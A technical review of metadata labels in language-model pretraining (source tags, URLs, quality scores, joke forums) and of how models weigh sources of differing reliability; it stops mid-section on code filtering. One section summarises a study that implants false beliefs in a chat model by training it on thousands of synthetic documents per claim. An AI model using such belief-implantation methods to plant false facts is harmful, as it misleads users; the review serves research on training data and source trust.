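CTRL was an early large model of this kind, with 1.63 billion parameters. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained it on 140 gigabytes of text and started every sequence with a "control code" for its source, such as Wikipedia, Books or one of about 45 subreddits. When prompted with "My neighbor is", the model wrote a complaint about a jerk if given the code for a relationships forum, and about a threatened lawsuit over a swimming pool if given the code for a legal advice forum.

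For ordinary web pages, the code was the page's address, and the model learned to use details in it. The researchers made up CNN addresses about a US president meeting a British prime minister. When the address had a 2007 date, the model wrote about Bush and Blair, and when it had a 2018 date, the model wrote about Trump and May.

CTRL already labelled jokes, with separate codes for r/jokes, r/joke and r/funny. The researchers also collected the karma of Reddit posts, but their list of codes doesn't include it. They did label Amazon reviews with their star ratings.

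Keskar and colleagues also used the model to find which code made a given sentence most likely. For "Global warming is a lie." the top three were r/unpopularopinion, r/conspiracy and r/science. Without the full stop, r/eli5 came first. They warn that the ranking can't measure whether a sentence is true, because people often make competing claims in the same forum. A science forum, for example, contains many posts that quote a false claim to correct it.

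CTRL always expected a code. Gao and colleagues wanted a model that also works without one, and their method, MeCo, has two stages:

1. For the first 90 percent of training, each document begins with "URL:" and the name of its site, such as en.wikipedia.org. The loss counts only the document's own tokens, so the model doesn't learn to write addresses.
2. For the last 10 percent, training continues on ordinary documents with no addresses.

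The researchers trained pairs of models in four sizes on the DCLM collection, one model in each pair with web addresses and the other without. They gave the models ten tests, with five worked examples in each prompt, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Average, ordinary | Average, MeCo | TruthfulQA, ordinary | TruthfulQA, MeCo |
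|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 160 billion | 51.5 | 51.7 | 39.2 | 37.9 |
| 1.6 billion | 160 billion | 55.7 | 56.7 | 35.2 | 38.5 |
| 3 billion | 160 billion | 59.2 | 59.8 | 38.1 | 36.4 |
| 8 billion | 80 billion | 57.8 | 58.4 | 35.2 | 35.0 |

A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained without the addresses needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7, so including them reduced the data needed by a third at that size. The crawl already records the addresses, and using them as labels adds almost no computation.

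Each figure comes from a single training run. To estimate the noise, Gao and colleagues repeated the last tenth of one ordinary run on three different sets of data, and the averages stayed within 0.2 points of each other. Runs that differ from the start would probably vary more, so the smallest model's gain of 0.2 points could be noise. But chance is unlikely to explain all the gains, because all four model sizes improved, and so did 1.6-billion-parameter models trained on two other web collections, by 0.8 and 1.1 points.

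TruthfulQA scores, by contrast, rose at one model size and fell at the other three, so addresses alone don't seem to make a model reliably better at avoiding popular misconceptions.

When the researchers left out the unlabelled final stage and tested the model without addresses, its average fell to 50.3, below the ordinary model's 55.7. Mixing the unlabelled documents in throughout training worked nearly as well as saving them for the end, with an average of 56.4.

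Even after the final stage, putting an address before a prompt affects the answer. Without worked examples, the 1.6-billion-parameter model scored 54.7 on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, when given no address. The address of the trivia site factmonster.com raised this to 60.9, and that of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts, lowered it to 53.6. Made-up addresses such as factquizmaster.com raised the model's average over the ten tests from 56.7 to 57.2, whereas an ordinary model gained only 0.1.

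The researchers also had the models write 4,096 short texts and used a classifier to score the texts for toxicity. When prompted with en.wikipedia.org, the MeCo model wrote texts that were several times less toxic than those an ordinary model wrote without a prompt. The address also made the ordinary model's texts less toxic, but by a smaller amount. Web text often mentions Wikipedia's address, so even an ordinary model probably learns something about what follows it.

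### What the address contributes

Gao and colleagues replaced each site's name with a random string, such as "7dsjuj3a-olp0", to test whether the addresses had to be meaningful. The average was again 56.7, so for these tests it was enough to label which documents came from the same place. The average fell to 56.2 when they used only the ending of the address, such as "org", presumably because the groups were too broad. A practical drawback of random strings is that a developer can't invent one that the model would associate with a trustworthy quiz site, as they could with a readable address.

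Grouping by site works badly for forums. MeCo labels every Reddit page www.reddit.com, so r/Jokes and r/AskHistorians share a label. A full Reddit address contains the subreddit and usually some words from the thread's title. If a comment recommends painting over the smoke alarm, the full address could show that the thread asked for the worst advice a landlord ever gave. Training with full addresses gave an average score of 56.8, practically the same as with site names, but none of the ten tests measures whether a model can recognise a forum joke.

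For news text, *MAPLE* (2026) found that including source information during pretraining gave a modest but consistent benefit over providing it only when the model answers a question. The web address probably provides most of the useful information, because it can reveal both the country and the outlet. The paper suggests that labels distinguishing books from web pages could help a model choose between formal and colloquial usage.

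### Addresses, quality scores and topics

Other kinds of label gave mixed results at first. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They labelled 90 percent of the documents and mixed in the unlabelled ones throughout training. They compared the full web address, a quality score from 0 to 5, and one of 576 combinations of topic and format as labels.

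Web addresses were the only labels that sped up training. When tested with five worked examples in the prompt, a model trained on 60 billion tokens with address labels matched an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. Quality scores and topics gave no gain, and a model trained with both addresses and quality scores performed worse than the ordinary model. MeCo's recipe gave no gain either. The researchers suggest that different data, models or testing software may explain why they couldn't reproduce MeCo's result.

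*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), a later study by an overlapping team, explains much of this. FineWeb-Edu keeps only pages rated 3 or higher, the paper points out, so the rounded quality label had just three values. The team tried a finer score, in steps of 0.1, and also had a language model write a free-form description of each page's topic and format.

| Label before the text | Average over nine tests |
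|---|---|
| None | 46.7 |
| Full address | 47.7 |
| Quality score, three levels | 46.6 |
| Quality score, in tenths | 47.3 |
| Topic and format, 576 combinations | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, free wording | 47.3 |
| The same five meaningless tokens every time | 47.1 |

The model with the finer quality score matched the ordinary model after 60 billion tokens, as did the model with addresses, and the model with free-form topics matched it after 80 billion. So quality and topic labels can speed up training if they are detailed enough. Free-form topics also worked nearly as well as addresses in an experiment by Gao and colleagues, but generating them took about as much computation as training the model.

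The last row of the table is a reason for caution, because the score still rose by 0.4 points with five tokens that are identical for every document and so carry no information about any of them. The detailed quality score gave a rise of 0.6. The researchers found that the model's attention to the identical tokens differed between good and bad documents, and suggest that the tokens help the model form its own representation of quality. Differences of half a point are also uncertain, because the researchers averaged three runs for each label that beat the ordinary model, while the ordinary model's scores are identical to those in the earlier paper and seem to come from one run.

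Both studies found that combining labels can cancel the benefit. In *Beyond URLs*, a model given both the address and the detailed quality score learned faster early on but ended up performing about as well as the ordinary model. A developer who wants to combine the forum, score, author and date in one label should test the combination first.

The same study placed labels after the text, so that the model had to predict them. Models trained with free-form topic labels in that position scored 47.3, and those trained with a three-level quality score reached 47.1. The labels that helped reduced the number of training tokens needed by about 20 percent. A joke label placed after the text would give the model practice at recognising jokes, but it would do little to separate a joke's claims from serious ones, because the model predicts the joke's text before it sees the label.

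A label that doesn't speed up training can still influence a model's answers. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, putting a suitable topic before the test questions raised the average score of the model trained with the 576 topic combinations from 46.7 to 47.5. A "joke" or "not joke" label is about as coarse as a label can be, so it probably wouldn't reduce the amount of training data needed, but it might still help the model distinguish jokes from other text.

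### When labels make a model worse

In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) studied labels using artificial languages with controlled rules. They generated each sentence in five steps, with two possible sets of rules for each step, which made 32 possible grammars. A label identified the rules used in the first step, the first three steps or all five. Half of the training sentences had labels, and the other half had blanks in their place.

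The researchers then gave the models the beginning of a sentence, without a label, and checked whether they completed it grammatically.

| Steps revealed by the label in training | 5-token prompt | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| Five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

With five-token prompts, the models trained with detailed labels failed almost completely. With longer prompts they recovered, and some did better than the model trained without labels. Full labels brought no clear gain at any prompt length.

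The explanation divides the task as in the Wikipedia and Reddit example. To continue an unlabelled text, a model has to guess which grammar it is reading and then continue the sentence in that grammar. A label identifies the grammar, so labelled sentences give the model no practice in guessing it. The missing practice hardly matters when the prompt is long, because the grammar is then easy to guess. When the researchers tried to identify the grammar from the models' internal states after five tokens, they did about as well as chance for the models trained with three or five labels.

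The drop to zero may exaggerate the damage, because one wrong token makes a whole sentence count as ungrammatical. On unlabelled text, the models' average next-token loss was practically the same whether or not they were trained with labels, so a developer who watched only the loss would miss the problem.

Results with real web text were similar in direction but less dramatic. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, address labels raised the average score by 1.1 points when the prompt contained five worked examples, but by only 0.2 when it contained none. People often ask assistants short questions, such as "How do I stop cheese sliding off pizza?", which contain few clues about whether the answer should resemble a recipe or a joke thread. A developer could put a suitable label before each question, or rely on the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Gao and colleagues didn't study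 how that training interacts with labels.

Castillo and colleagues have the model produce its own labels. Before writing each passage of roughly 256 tokens, the model predicts the passage's features from a vocabulary of 844. The labels reach the model through a separate channel that the text can't alter, and their 3-billion-parameter model resisted hostile prompts better than comparable open models. Because each passage has its own label, a joke in the middle of a serious thread could get a different label from the passages around it. But the features come from another language model that is given only the text, with no information from the forum or author, so a deadpan joke could easily get the features of sincere advice.

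### Labels and the capacity for facts

Labels may also help a model store useful facts when most of its training text is worthless. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) tested this in *Physics of Language Models* with short biographies of invented people, which gave details such as birthday, birthplace and employer. They generated these facts at random, which let them estimate how many bits of information a model had stored.

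One eighth of the training tokens came from useful biographies, and the rest were junk. Each useful fact appeared 100 times. The model stored up to 20 times less useful knowledge than one trained on the same 100 exposures without the junk. When a special token marked the start of every useful biography, the reduction was only twofold.

Without junk, a model can store about 1 bit per parameter after 100 exposures, or about 100 million bits for a model with 100 million parameters. In the worst case, junk would reduce this to 5 million bits, and the marker would bring it back to 50 million. More repetition also helps. After 300 exposures, junk without a marker cut storage by a factor of three, while a model trained with junk and a marker stored as much as one trained without junk for 100 exposures.

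Without being told, the model could learn that the marker meant "useful", because the facts after it recurred during training and storing them improved the model's predictions. Allen-Zhu and Li expect site names to work the same way, with the model learning which sites are worth remembering.

However, the junk consisted of unrelated facts that hardly ever recurred, taken from biographies of 100 million other invented people. In one version of the experiment, each of these people appeared 0.2 times on average, so most never appeared. No junk biography gave the wrong birthday for a person in the useful data. The experiment therefore shows that a label can help a model use its limited capacity for facts that recur, but not that a label helps it reject a false version of a fact.

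Jokes and mistakes on the web, such as the story that glass flows, are often false versions of useful facts. Popular errors also recur, so storing them lowers the model's training loss. When Allen-Zhu and Li drew the junk from facts about only 1,000 people, so that the same facts came up constantly, the junk did not reduce how much useful knowledge the model stored. A copypasta joke might likewise take up little capacity, but the model would learn it very well.

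Marking the junk instead of the useful text also worked. The researchers consider this less practical because junk comes from so many sites. Marking jokes may be easier, since a humour subreddit's name already serves as a marker.

### Labels for votes, authors and joke forums

*StarCoder* (2023) describes a code model with 15.5 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens. Some of its training files carried a label based on their project's GitHub stars, which are similar to votes. The developers sorted the star counts into five ranges, from 0 to over 1,000, so that the model wouldn't learn exact numbers. They included the star label, the project name and the file name independently, each with a probability of 20 percent, so about half of the files had none of the three. The effect of the stars can't be determined from the model's test scores, which also reflect the rest of its training.

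Reddit votes need more preparation because typical counts vary so much between subreddits. *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (2022) therefore recorded only whether a comment's votes were positive or negative. Recording the comment's rank within its subreddit or thread, in steps of 5 or 10 percent, would keep more detail.

A label that records a post's votes should also name the forum or mark jokes, because in a study described in *The anatomy of Reddit* (2018), jokes tended to score higher than a model predicted.

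The closest tested method to labelling text by votes comes from Tomasz Korbak and colleagues, who in 2023 put a "good" or "bad" marker before segments of pretraining text. They based the markers on automatic scores of the text rather than votes. According to Castillo and colleagues, the markers reduced undesirable output without harming the model's other abilities.

The evidence on forum and author labels comes from models that predict what readers like, so it doesn't show what these labels would do in pretraining. In *ComPO* (2024), naming the subreddit made such a model better at picking the answer a community preferred. In *ValueScope* (2024), the post's title and the time of posting clearly improved predictions of votes, but author information helped only in certain subreddits, such as r/libertarian.

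The test with random strings suggests that an author label could use a code for each account instead of a real name to group its posts, though most accounts write too little for a model to learn much about them. *StarCoder* replaced the names in GitHub discussions with numbers that restarted in each conversation. These numbers show the model who is answering whom, but they don't link an author's posts across conversations. A developer could also label each account with a rough estimate of its joke rate, which would work even for accounts with few posts.

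Joke forums are the easiest to label, and CTRL did so in 2019. None of these studies compares models that differ only in whether jokes were labelled, so they don't show whether labels keep the jokes' claims out of answers to serious questions.

A joke label also has to be on the right text. If the label is a web address, the model might learn from the geology company's copy of The Onion's article that geologists recommend eating rocks. Labelling the joke itself, based on its flair, thread or known original, would avoid this when that evidence is available.

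MeCo's final stage poses another problem because it removes the labels from all text, including jokes. A developer could leave known jokes out of that stage so that the model mostly associates unlabelled text with sincere writing. The developer could also sample jokes less often in the earlier stage.

None of these labels would mark the popular post about flowing glass as wrong, so a model that had learned to rely on them would be likely to repeat it.

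## Checking whether a model learns which sources to trust

A model might learn which sources are usually right, even though a source label doesn't show whether a text is right. If claims under one label usually agree with the rest of the training text and claims under another usually contradict it, training could make the model believe new claims from the first source more readily. In this research, a model "believes" a claim if it answers related questions as though the claim were true. A developer could then label misleading text by source, leave it in the training data, and rely on the model to discount it.

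### Two random tags and 4,000 famous people

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a model learns which sources to trust, using an artificial dataset covering 4,000 famous people. They replaced most of the names with random aliases. One-line definitions link the aliases to names, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The first word is a tag that stands for a source. It is a random six-character string, so the model can't know anything about it beforehand. They also wrote six questions about each person, on gender, birth, death, region, occupation and nationality. A typical one is "What did xyz do?", to which the answer is "Queen".

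The researchers took Pythia, a pretrained model with 2.8 billion parameters, and trained it further in two stages:

1. The model trains on questions with their answers, and on definitions. One tag has 1,000 definitions that all fit the answers. The other has 1,000 that all conflict with them. For example, it defines an alias as Socrates when the answers say that this person lived in the UK.
2. The model trains only on definitions, for new aliases and people that did not appear in the first stage. Each tag introduces 320 of them.

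The researchers then asked about the new aliases and counted an answer as correct if it fitted the person named in the definition, regardless of the definition's tag. A model that ignored the tags would do equally well on both groups.

The second stage doesn't reward the model for treating the tags differently. It contains no questions, and the model learned to predict both kinds of definition equally well. Any difference in the answers must therefore arise because the first stage changed how the model learns. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary next-token training produces it without any special method for learning how to learn.

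The model answered more questions correctly about aliases introduced with the reliable tag. The gap was small but persisted across 20 repetitions, each with new tags, aliases and groups of people. It was wider when the model was asked directly for the name behind an alias, and it also appeared with a second dataset about films, books and other creative works.

In Pythia models, the gap first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and grew with model size. This may depend more on knowledge than on size, since a model must have learned, for example, that Socrates never lived in the UK before it can detect that a definition is wrong.

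The gap also widened as the tags became more reliable. The researchers varied the share of the good tag's definitions that fitted the answers, and gave the bad tag the same share of conflicting ones. At 50 percent, the tags carried no information and had no effect on the model. At 95 percent, the tag mattered more than the evidence. The model absorbed the good tag's few false definitions more than the bad tag's few true ones, even though it had trained on answers that contradicted the false ones.

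That last result raises a concern about earnest errors. If a model has learned to trust a generally accurate science forum, that trust could make it learn the forum's few mistakes more readily.

The second stage also included a third tag that the model had not seen before. On questions asking for a name, the model did better with this new tag than with the reliable one, although one would expect the new tag to fall between the reliable and unreliable ones. This remains unexplained. Perhaps the first stage mainly taught the model to discount the unreliable tag, but then it should have done equally well with the new and reliable tags. When the researchers mixed both stages into a single run, which is closer to how pretraining works, the model did better with the reliable tag than with the new one.

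### A possible mechanism, and its limits

Each training step moves the model's weights in a direction, the gradient, that makes the current text more probable. A step on "qwerty xyz Cleopatra" can also make "Queen" a more probable answer about xyz, provided that the gradient for the definition, $g_D$, points roughly the same way as the gradient for the question, $g_Q$. A common measure of this is

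$$\cos\theta = \frac{g_D \cdot g_Q}{\lVert g_D\rVert\,\lVert g_Q\rVert}$$

which is 1 when the directions are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. After the first stage, and before any training on the new definitions, Krasheninnikov and colleagues found higher values for definitions with the reliable tag. The same sentence therefore teaches the model more about the answers when the good tag precedes it.

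It is less clear why the gradients line up this way. One theory is that training on small batches causes it. The effect shrank as batches grew and almost vanished when a single batch held the entire dataset, but the model also got worse at everything else. It's hard to say what this implies for pretraining, where batches are far larger than in these experiments but still a tiny part of the data.

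Another explanation is that the tags come to mean something like "this is true" and "this is false". Krasheninnikov and colleagues find this explanation helpful but point out that nobody could have predicted the result from it, since no training text rewards the model for applying those meanings to new people. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) offers a similar explanation, in which the model infers a source's reliability from the training data.

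The effect is also fragile. On questions asking for a name, it appeared only when the name came last in the definition. Forum posts follow no such pattern, and they seldom come with anything like the five exam questions that showed whether a definition was right. The researchers acknowledge that they used only toy data.

In this experiment, "reliable" also means only that a source agrees with the rest of the training text, so popular misconceptions cause the same problem as in truth discovery. The researchers warn that these could mislead a model. Even if implicit meta-learning works on real text, it should therefore do more against jokes than against sincere errors that many people share.

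### Training on text marked as false

A warning in plain English ought to be easier to learn from than a random tag. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested such warnings while studying how to implant false beliefs in Llama 3.3 70B, a finished chat model. For each false claim, they had another model write 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treat the claim as true. They then trained Llama on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

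The 24 claims ranged from plausible ones, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air, to absurd ones, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. Training without warnings usually worked. For example, a model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F would use the wrong temperature when writing software for an oven.

The researchers then put a notice at the top of every document, stating that someone had inserted the document into the training data to make models believe something false. A longer version also identified which parts were false. Both notices weakened belief in the absurd claims but had little or no effect on belief in the plausible ones. When the researchers asked the model whether such documents were trustworthy, it easily recognised that they were false, but training on them still instilled the claims.

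The researchers did prevent this in one variant, where they replaced the documents with chats and added an instruction telling the model that the claims were false but to pretend they were true. When they later removed the instruction, the model no longer believed the claims. They suggest that the training had changed how the model role-plays but not its ordinary answers. The same kind of instruction worked only partially when placed above ordinary documents, which are what developers have when training on web text.

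The apparent source made no clear difference either. Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to credit well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or nobody, and the model learned the claims to about the same degree each time. In some tests, replacing technical language with everyday words lowered belief in the claims, but it also changed the documents in other ways.

These results seem to contradict the experiment with random tags, but the two set-ups differ in an important way. With the random tags, the model had trained on 1,000 definitions under the bad tag along with answers that contradicted them, which gave it evidence that the tag marked unreliable text. It had no such evidence about the warnings, because it had never trained on documents with a warning alongside other text showing that their claims were wrong. The amount of repetition was also extreme, since belief in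 a claim typically emerged after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and few forum jokes other than copypasta are repeated that often.

Still, a developer shouldn't expect a "joke" label to stop a model from learning a plausible claim as fact just because the model can interpret the word. The notices helped with claims that conflicted strongly with what the model had already learned. The claim about eating rocks is probably closer to that group, while the claim that glass flows is probably closer to the plausible group. Labels may therefore help least with plausible claims, which are the ones the developer most needs them for.

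A model can come to rely more on a label if the label has matched the text that follows it in training. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on documents about thousands of false facts, each document preceded by a tag that stated its fact. They then put new false facts in the tag and asked simple questions. The original model acted on the fact without mentioning the tag in 9 percent of responses. Training on 100 facts raised this to 65 percent, and training on 10,000 raised it to 86 percent. The model had learned that whatever the tag states is true in the text that follows. But the new fact is in the prompt when the model answers, so the experiment doesn't show that the model would learn a fact differently because of its label.

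### Telling a finished model to ignore a source

Other researchers have tested finished models by putting sources of different quality in the prompt. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) uses documents that a language model wrote about invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters. Each document imitates the style of a particular site, such as Encyclopaedia Britannica, Reddit, 4chan or a fan fiction site, and carries a matching source label. Since the subjects don't exist, the tested model can't answer from memory.

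The test has three tasks, and every prompt tells the model to disregard untrustworthy sources. In one, the only relevant document is unreliable, and the model should say it doesn't know. In another, a reliable and an unreliable document disagree about a number, such as an agency's budget. In the last, the model writes a factual summary based on one reliable and one unreliable document, and fails if it includes a detail from the unreliable one.

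The table gives the error rates when the unreliable document is fan fiction. In the last two rows, the reliable document is in the style of Britannica.

| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan fiction is the only source | 99.8% | 71.3% | 96.7% | 99.8% |
| The two sources disagree | 24.3% | 6.7% | 2.3% | 2.8% |
| Summary of both sources | 29.5% | 6.7% | 33.5% | 48.7% |

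The models o3 and o4-mini nearly always chose the encyclopedia's number over the story's, so they could tell the sources apart. But when no better source was available, they repeated the story's number almost every time, despite the instruction to abstain. In one summary task, Gemini's reasoning described fan fiction as "creative writing, not a factual source", but Gemini then named a grant programme that existed only in the story.

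Reddit misled the models more often. Details found only in the Reddit-style document appeared in 57 to 87 percent of the four models' summaries, depending on the model and the reliable source. Including these details was not always clearly wrong, because a Reddit user can be right about a government agency, and Ahdritz and Kleiman class forums as potentially trustworthy. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

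### Which source wins a disagreement

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, measured preferences among kinds of source in 13 models with downloadable weights. They built 7,440 pairs of tables about fictional people, places and things, in which the two tables differ in one equally plausible detail, such as a date of birth. The model has to choose between the two values. The researchers first measured the probability of value A with no sources given, then again with a source attached to each table:

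$$\text{preference} = P(A \mid \text{sources}) - P(A \mid \text{no sources})$$

If a model assigns a date a 50 percent probability without sources, and 70 percent when a government registry supports that date and a social media account supports a different one, its preference for the registry is 20 percentage points. The researchers presented every pair of tables in both orders so that any tendency to pick the first one would cancel out.

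Overall, the models preferred government sources to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media accounts. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both government sources and newspapers above individuals and social media accounts. Part of the preference for government sources may reflect relevance, because the researchers matched the agency to the subject, attributing facts about a person to a civil registry. The models also favoured newspapers with higher circulation and accounts with more followers.

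The models responded much more to repeated text than to the number of accounts behind it. When the prompt showed the social media account's table twice and the government's once, every model switched from the government's value to the repeated one. The average shift was 30 points, although the second copy came from the same account and added no evidence. Copies from two different accounts produced a shift of 34 points. But when the prompt credited both accounts above a single copy of the table, the shift was only 6 points and the models kept favouring the government.

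Telling models to consider credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough. Schuster and colleagues had more success training a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answer when a table was repeated as the original model gave when it wasn't. Combined with a prompt about credibility, the training reduced the effect of repetition by nearly 80 percent and kept at least 72.5 percent of the original preferences.

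### Misjudging a source or failing to use the judgement

A model may trust a bad source because it misjudges the source's reliability, or because it doesn't use a correct judgment when answering. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, separated these failures with a benchmark called Learn2Discern. They ask a model a question with a numerical answer, such as the ratio of teachers to pupils in Haiti in 1984. Then they tell it that a named news site gives a particular figure, and ask again. The site's figure is the true value multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3. The 132 sites vary in popularity and in reliability, which the researchers measured by combining outside ratings.

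A model that uses sources well should change its answer more when information comes from a more reliable site. Over nearly 670,000 trials with 13 models, this hardly happened. The rank correlation between the size of the change and the site's reliability was 0.03 overall, and 0.07 for the site's popularity. These figures compare raw changes across questions with very different scales, which could hide a real effect. But when trials with the same question and multiplier were compared, the more reliable site produced the larger change only 51 or 52 percent of the time, where chance would give 50.

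To find out why, the researchers had the models rate each site's reliability before answering again. The models' ratings correlated at 0.41 with the outside ratings, so they were moderately accurate. The changes in the models' answers correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings, so the models used those ratings only in part. The second correlation may overstate how much they used them. If a model already had the claim in its input when it rated the site, it could have given the site a low rating because the number was implausible, then ignored the number for the same reason.

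Asking for the rating raised the correlation between the changes and the outside ratings to 0.089, which is still very low. Larger and newer models were better at identifying claims that would bring them closer to the truth, but no better at using the source. GPT-5 scored only 0.032 on source reliability, about the same score as much older models.

Ashkinaze et al. and Schuster et al. seem to disagree about whether sources influence models, but their tests differ. A government registry and an anonymous account are easier to tell apart than two news sites. Schuster's models also had no prior information about the fictional subjects, so the source was one of the few cues they had, whereas the models in Learn2Discern already had their own answers.

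Models seem to rate some famous outlets as more credible than others. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) gave an image-reading model the same articles under eight different newspaper and broadcaster names. Its credibility judgements correlated at 0.88 with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. The model must have learned this ranking in training, but it could have done so from articles that call a tabloid unreliable, so the result doesn't show that it learned to judge outlets by the accuracy of their claims.

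Models can use a source's track record when it is in the prompt. In Guan's *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), six models read a log of river forecasts by two fictional villagers, one of whom was right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. On a scale from 0 to 100, the models rated a new forecast 15.5 to 41.1 points more believable when it came from the better forecaster. Five of them also favored the better forecaster by 18 to 30 points on claims about natural causes, such as conditions in the goat pens causing a fever, but by at most 6 points on claims about spirits. This resembles the experiment with random tags, except that the log lists every forecast beside its outcome. In training text, a claim and the evidence against it may be millions of documents apart.

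### From the prompt to the training data

These tests of finished models are only indirect evidence about training. In a prompt, the model sees the source and the claim together and can compare them while it writes its answer. In pretraining, it only predicts the next token, and the claim may come up much later in an answer to a question that mentions no source. In Slocum's results, the same model that recognised the warnings in a prompt still absorbed the plausible claims beneath them in training.

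The failures may also have causes other than pretraining. Developers train assistants to use the documents that users give them, which could explain why so many repeated the fan fiction. Ahdritz and Kleiman also point to the usual lack of source labels in pretraining, and suggest that adding web addresses might help. Poor results from models trained without labels don't show that labels would fail. Even a model that did well might not have given less weight to bad sources while it was learning.

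A more direct test would use real forum text. A developer could plant invented claims in a labelled joke forum and a labelled advice forum, equally often and in similar wording, then train a model and ask about the claims without any label. Training a second model with the two sets of claims swapped would control for some claims being easier to believe. If both models repeated the joke forum's claims as often as the advice forum's, the labels would not have protected them, and the developer would have to lower the joke forum's weight instead.

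## Testing a metadata filter by training on what it keeps

A developer who removes or down-weights a joke forum expects the remaining text to make a better model. An ablation can test this directly by comparing models trained on filtered and unfiltered text. Only a few published ablations filter by popularity alone, and none showed that keeping the most popular text improved the model.

### A fair comparison

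The two models should have the same architecture, training settings and number of training tokens, so that only the text differs. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) built the DCLM benchmark around this rule in *DataComp-LM*. They supply a pool of web text, fixed training code and 53 tests, and entrants can change only the data.

The unfiltered model should train on a random sample of the pool that is as large as the filtered set. Suppose a filter keeps 30 billion of 100 billion tokens and each model trains on 90 billion. The filtered model would go through its data three times, while a model trained on the whole pool would hardly repeat anything, an advantage unrelated to which text the filter keeps. Training the unfiltered model on a random 30 billion tokens removes that advantage, because it also repeats its data three times. Comparing the filtered model with one trained on the whole pool is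 still useful for deciding whether to filter at all.

A second control, a random sample with the same mix of lengths and forums as the text the filter keeps, can show why a filter works. A filter based on authors' joke rates would probably remove many short comments, so any gain might come from the longer text that remains. If training on the random sample works just as well, the author records added nothing and a simple length rule would have taken less work.

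Two runs on equivalent data also differ by chance. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of $s$, and the developer trains $n$ models on each dataset, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

$$s\sqrt{2/n}$$

If $s$ is 0.4 points, the standard error of the difference is 0.57 points with one run each and 0.25 with five runs each. A gap of half a point therefore means little with one run each but is fairly convincing with five.

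Small models train quickly enough to allow repeated runs. In DCLM, a run with 1.4 billion parameters takes about 240 hours on one H100 processor, and the largest takes 7,300. When Li and colleagues compared ten ways of selecting data, the scores of the 1.4-billion-parameter models correlated at 0.96 with those of models five times as large. However, small models do no better than guessing on some tests. Those with about a billion parameters score around 25 percent on MMLU if the test counts only which answer letter they choose. Comparing the probabilities they give to the full answers reveals differences between models earlier.

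Truthfulness needs its own score, separate from the average of DCLM's 53 tests. One of those tests measures whether a model can tell popular misconceptions from facts, but a 10-point gain on it would raise the average by only 0.19 points. The test also has just 219 questions, so a single model's accuracy on it is uncertain by about 3 points either way.

### PageRank

PageRank is a kind of popularity measure for the whole web, based on links. Li and colleagues used PageRank scores for whole sites, taken from Common Crawl's link graph, to divide a cleaned web collection into fifths. They trained each 1.4-billion-parameter model on 28.8 billion tokens, drawn either from one fifth or from all five. The models' scores are averages over 22 tests, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

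| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| All fifths together | 27.8 |
| Highest PageRank | 26.1 |
| Second fifth | 27.3 |
| Third fifth | 26.6 |
| Fourth fifth | 26.3 |
| Lowest PageRank | 27.1 |

The scores don't rise or fall steadily with PageRank, and the best-linked sites did worst. The mixture may have beaten all of its parts because each fifth lacks kinds of pages that the others contain, but chance could also explain it. With one run for each dataset, the mixture would come first one time in six even if all six datasets were equally good. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't explore variation between runs sufficiently, and elsewhere they give 27.5 as the score for the unfiltered collection. So the experiment is good evidence that selecting by PageRank doesn't help, but weaker evidence that it does harm.

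They also compared the top fifth with filters that read the text.

| Filter | Average over 22 tests | Average over 53 tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 14.6 |
| Top fifth by PageRank | 26.1 | 12.9 |
| Removing pages with similar meanings | 27.1 | 13.8 |
| Classifier using another model's summary of each page | 27.2 | 14.0 |
| Asking a language model whether the page is useful | 28.6 | 14.3 |
| Keeping pages that a small model predicts well | 29.0 | 15.0 |
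| Keeping pages where a small model is confident | 29.2 | 14.7 |
| fastText word classifier | 30.2 | 15.4 |

The simple word classifier, whose good examples included upvoted Reddit answers, did best, and PageRank did worst on both averages. But a single score for all of Reddit is very crude, so finer signals, such as an author's record within one forum, might still work.

### GitHub stars

In *SantaCoder*, Ben Allal, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether training on code from popular projects makes a better code model. They started with 268 gigabytes of Python, Java and JavaScript, where more than 40 percent of the files came from projects with no stars. Keeping only files from projects with at least 5 stars left 83 gigabytes. They trained one model with 1.1 billion parameters on each version, for 118 billion tokens.

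The main tests ask a model to write short programs and then run hidden checks on them. The score pass@$k$ estimates the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts works. If $c$ of 200 attempts work, it is

$$1 - \binom{200-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{200}{k}$$

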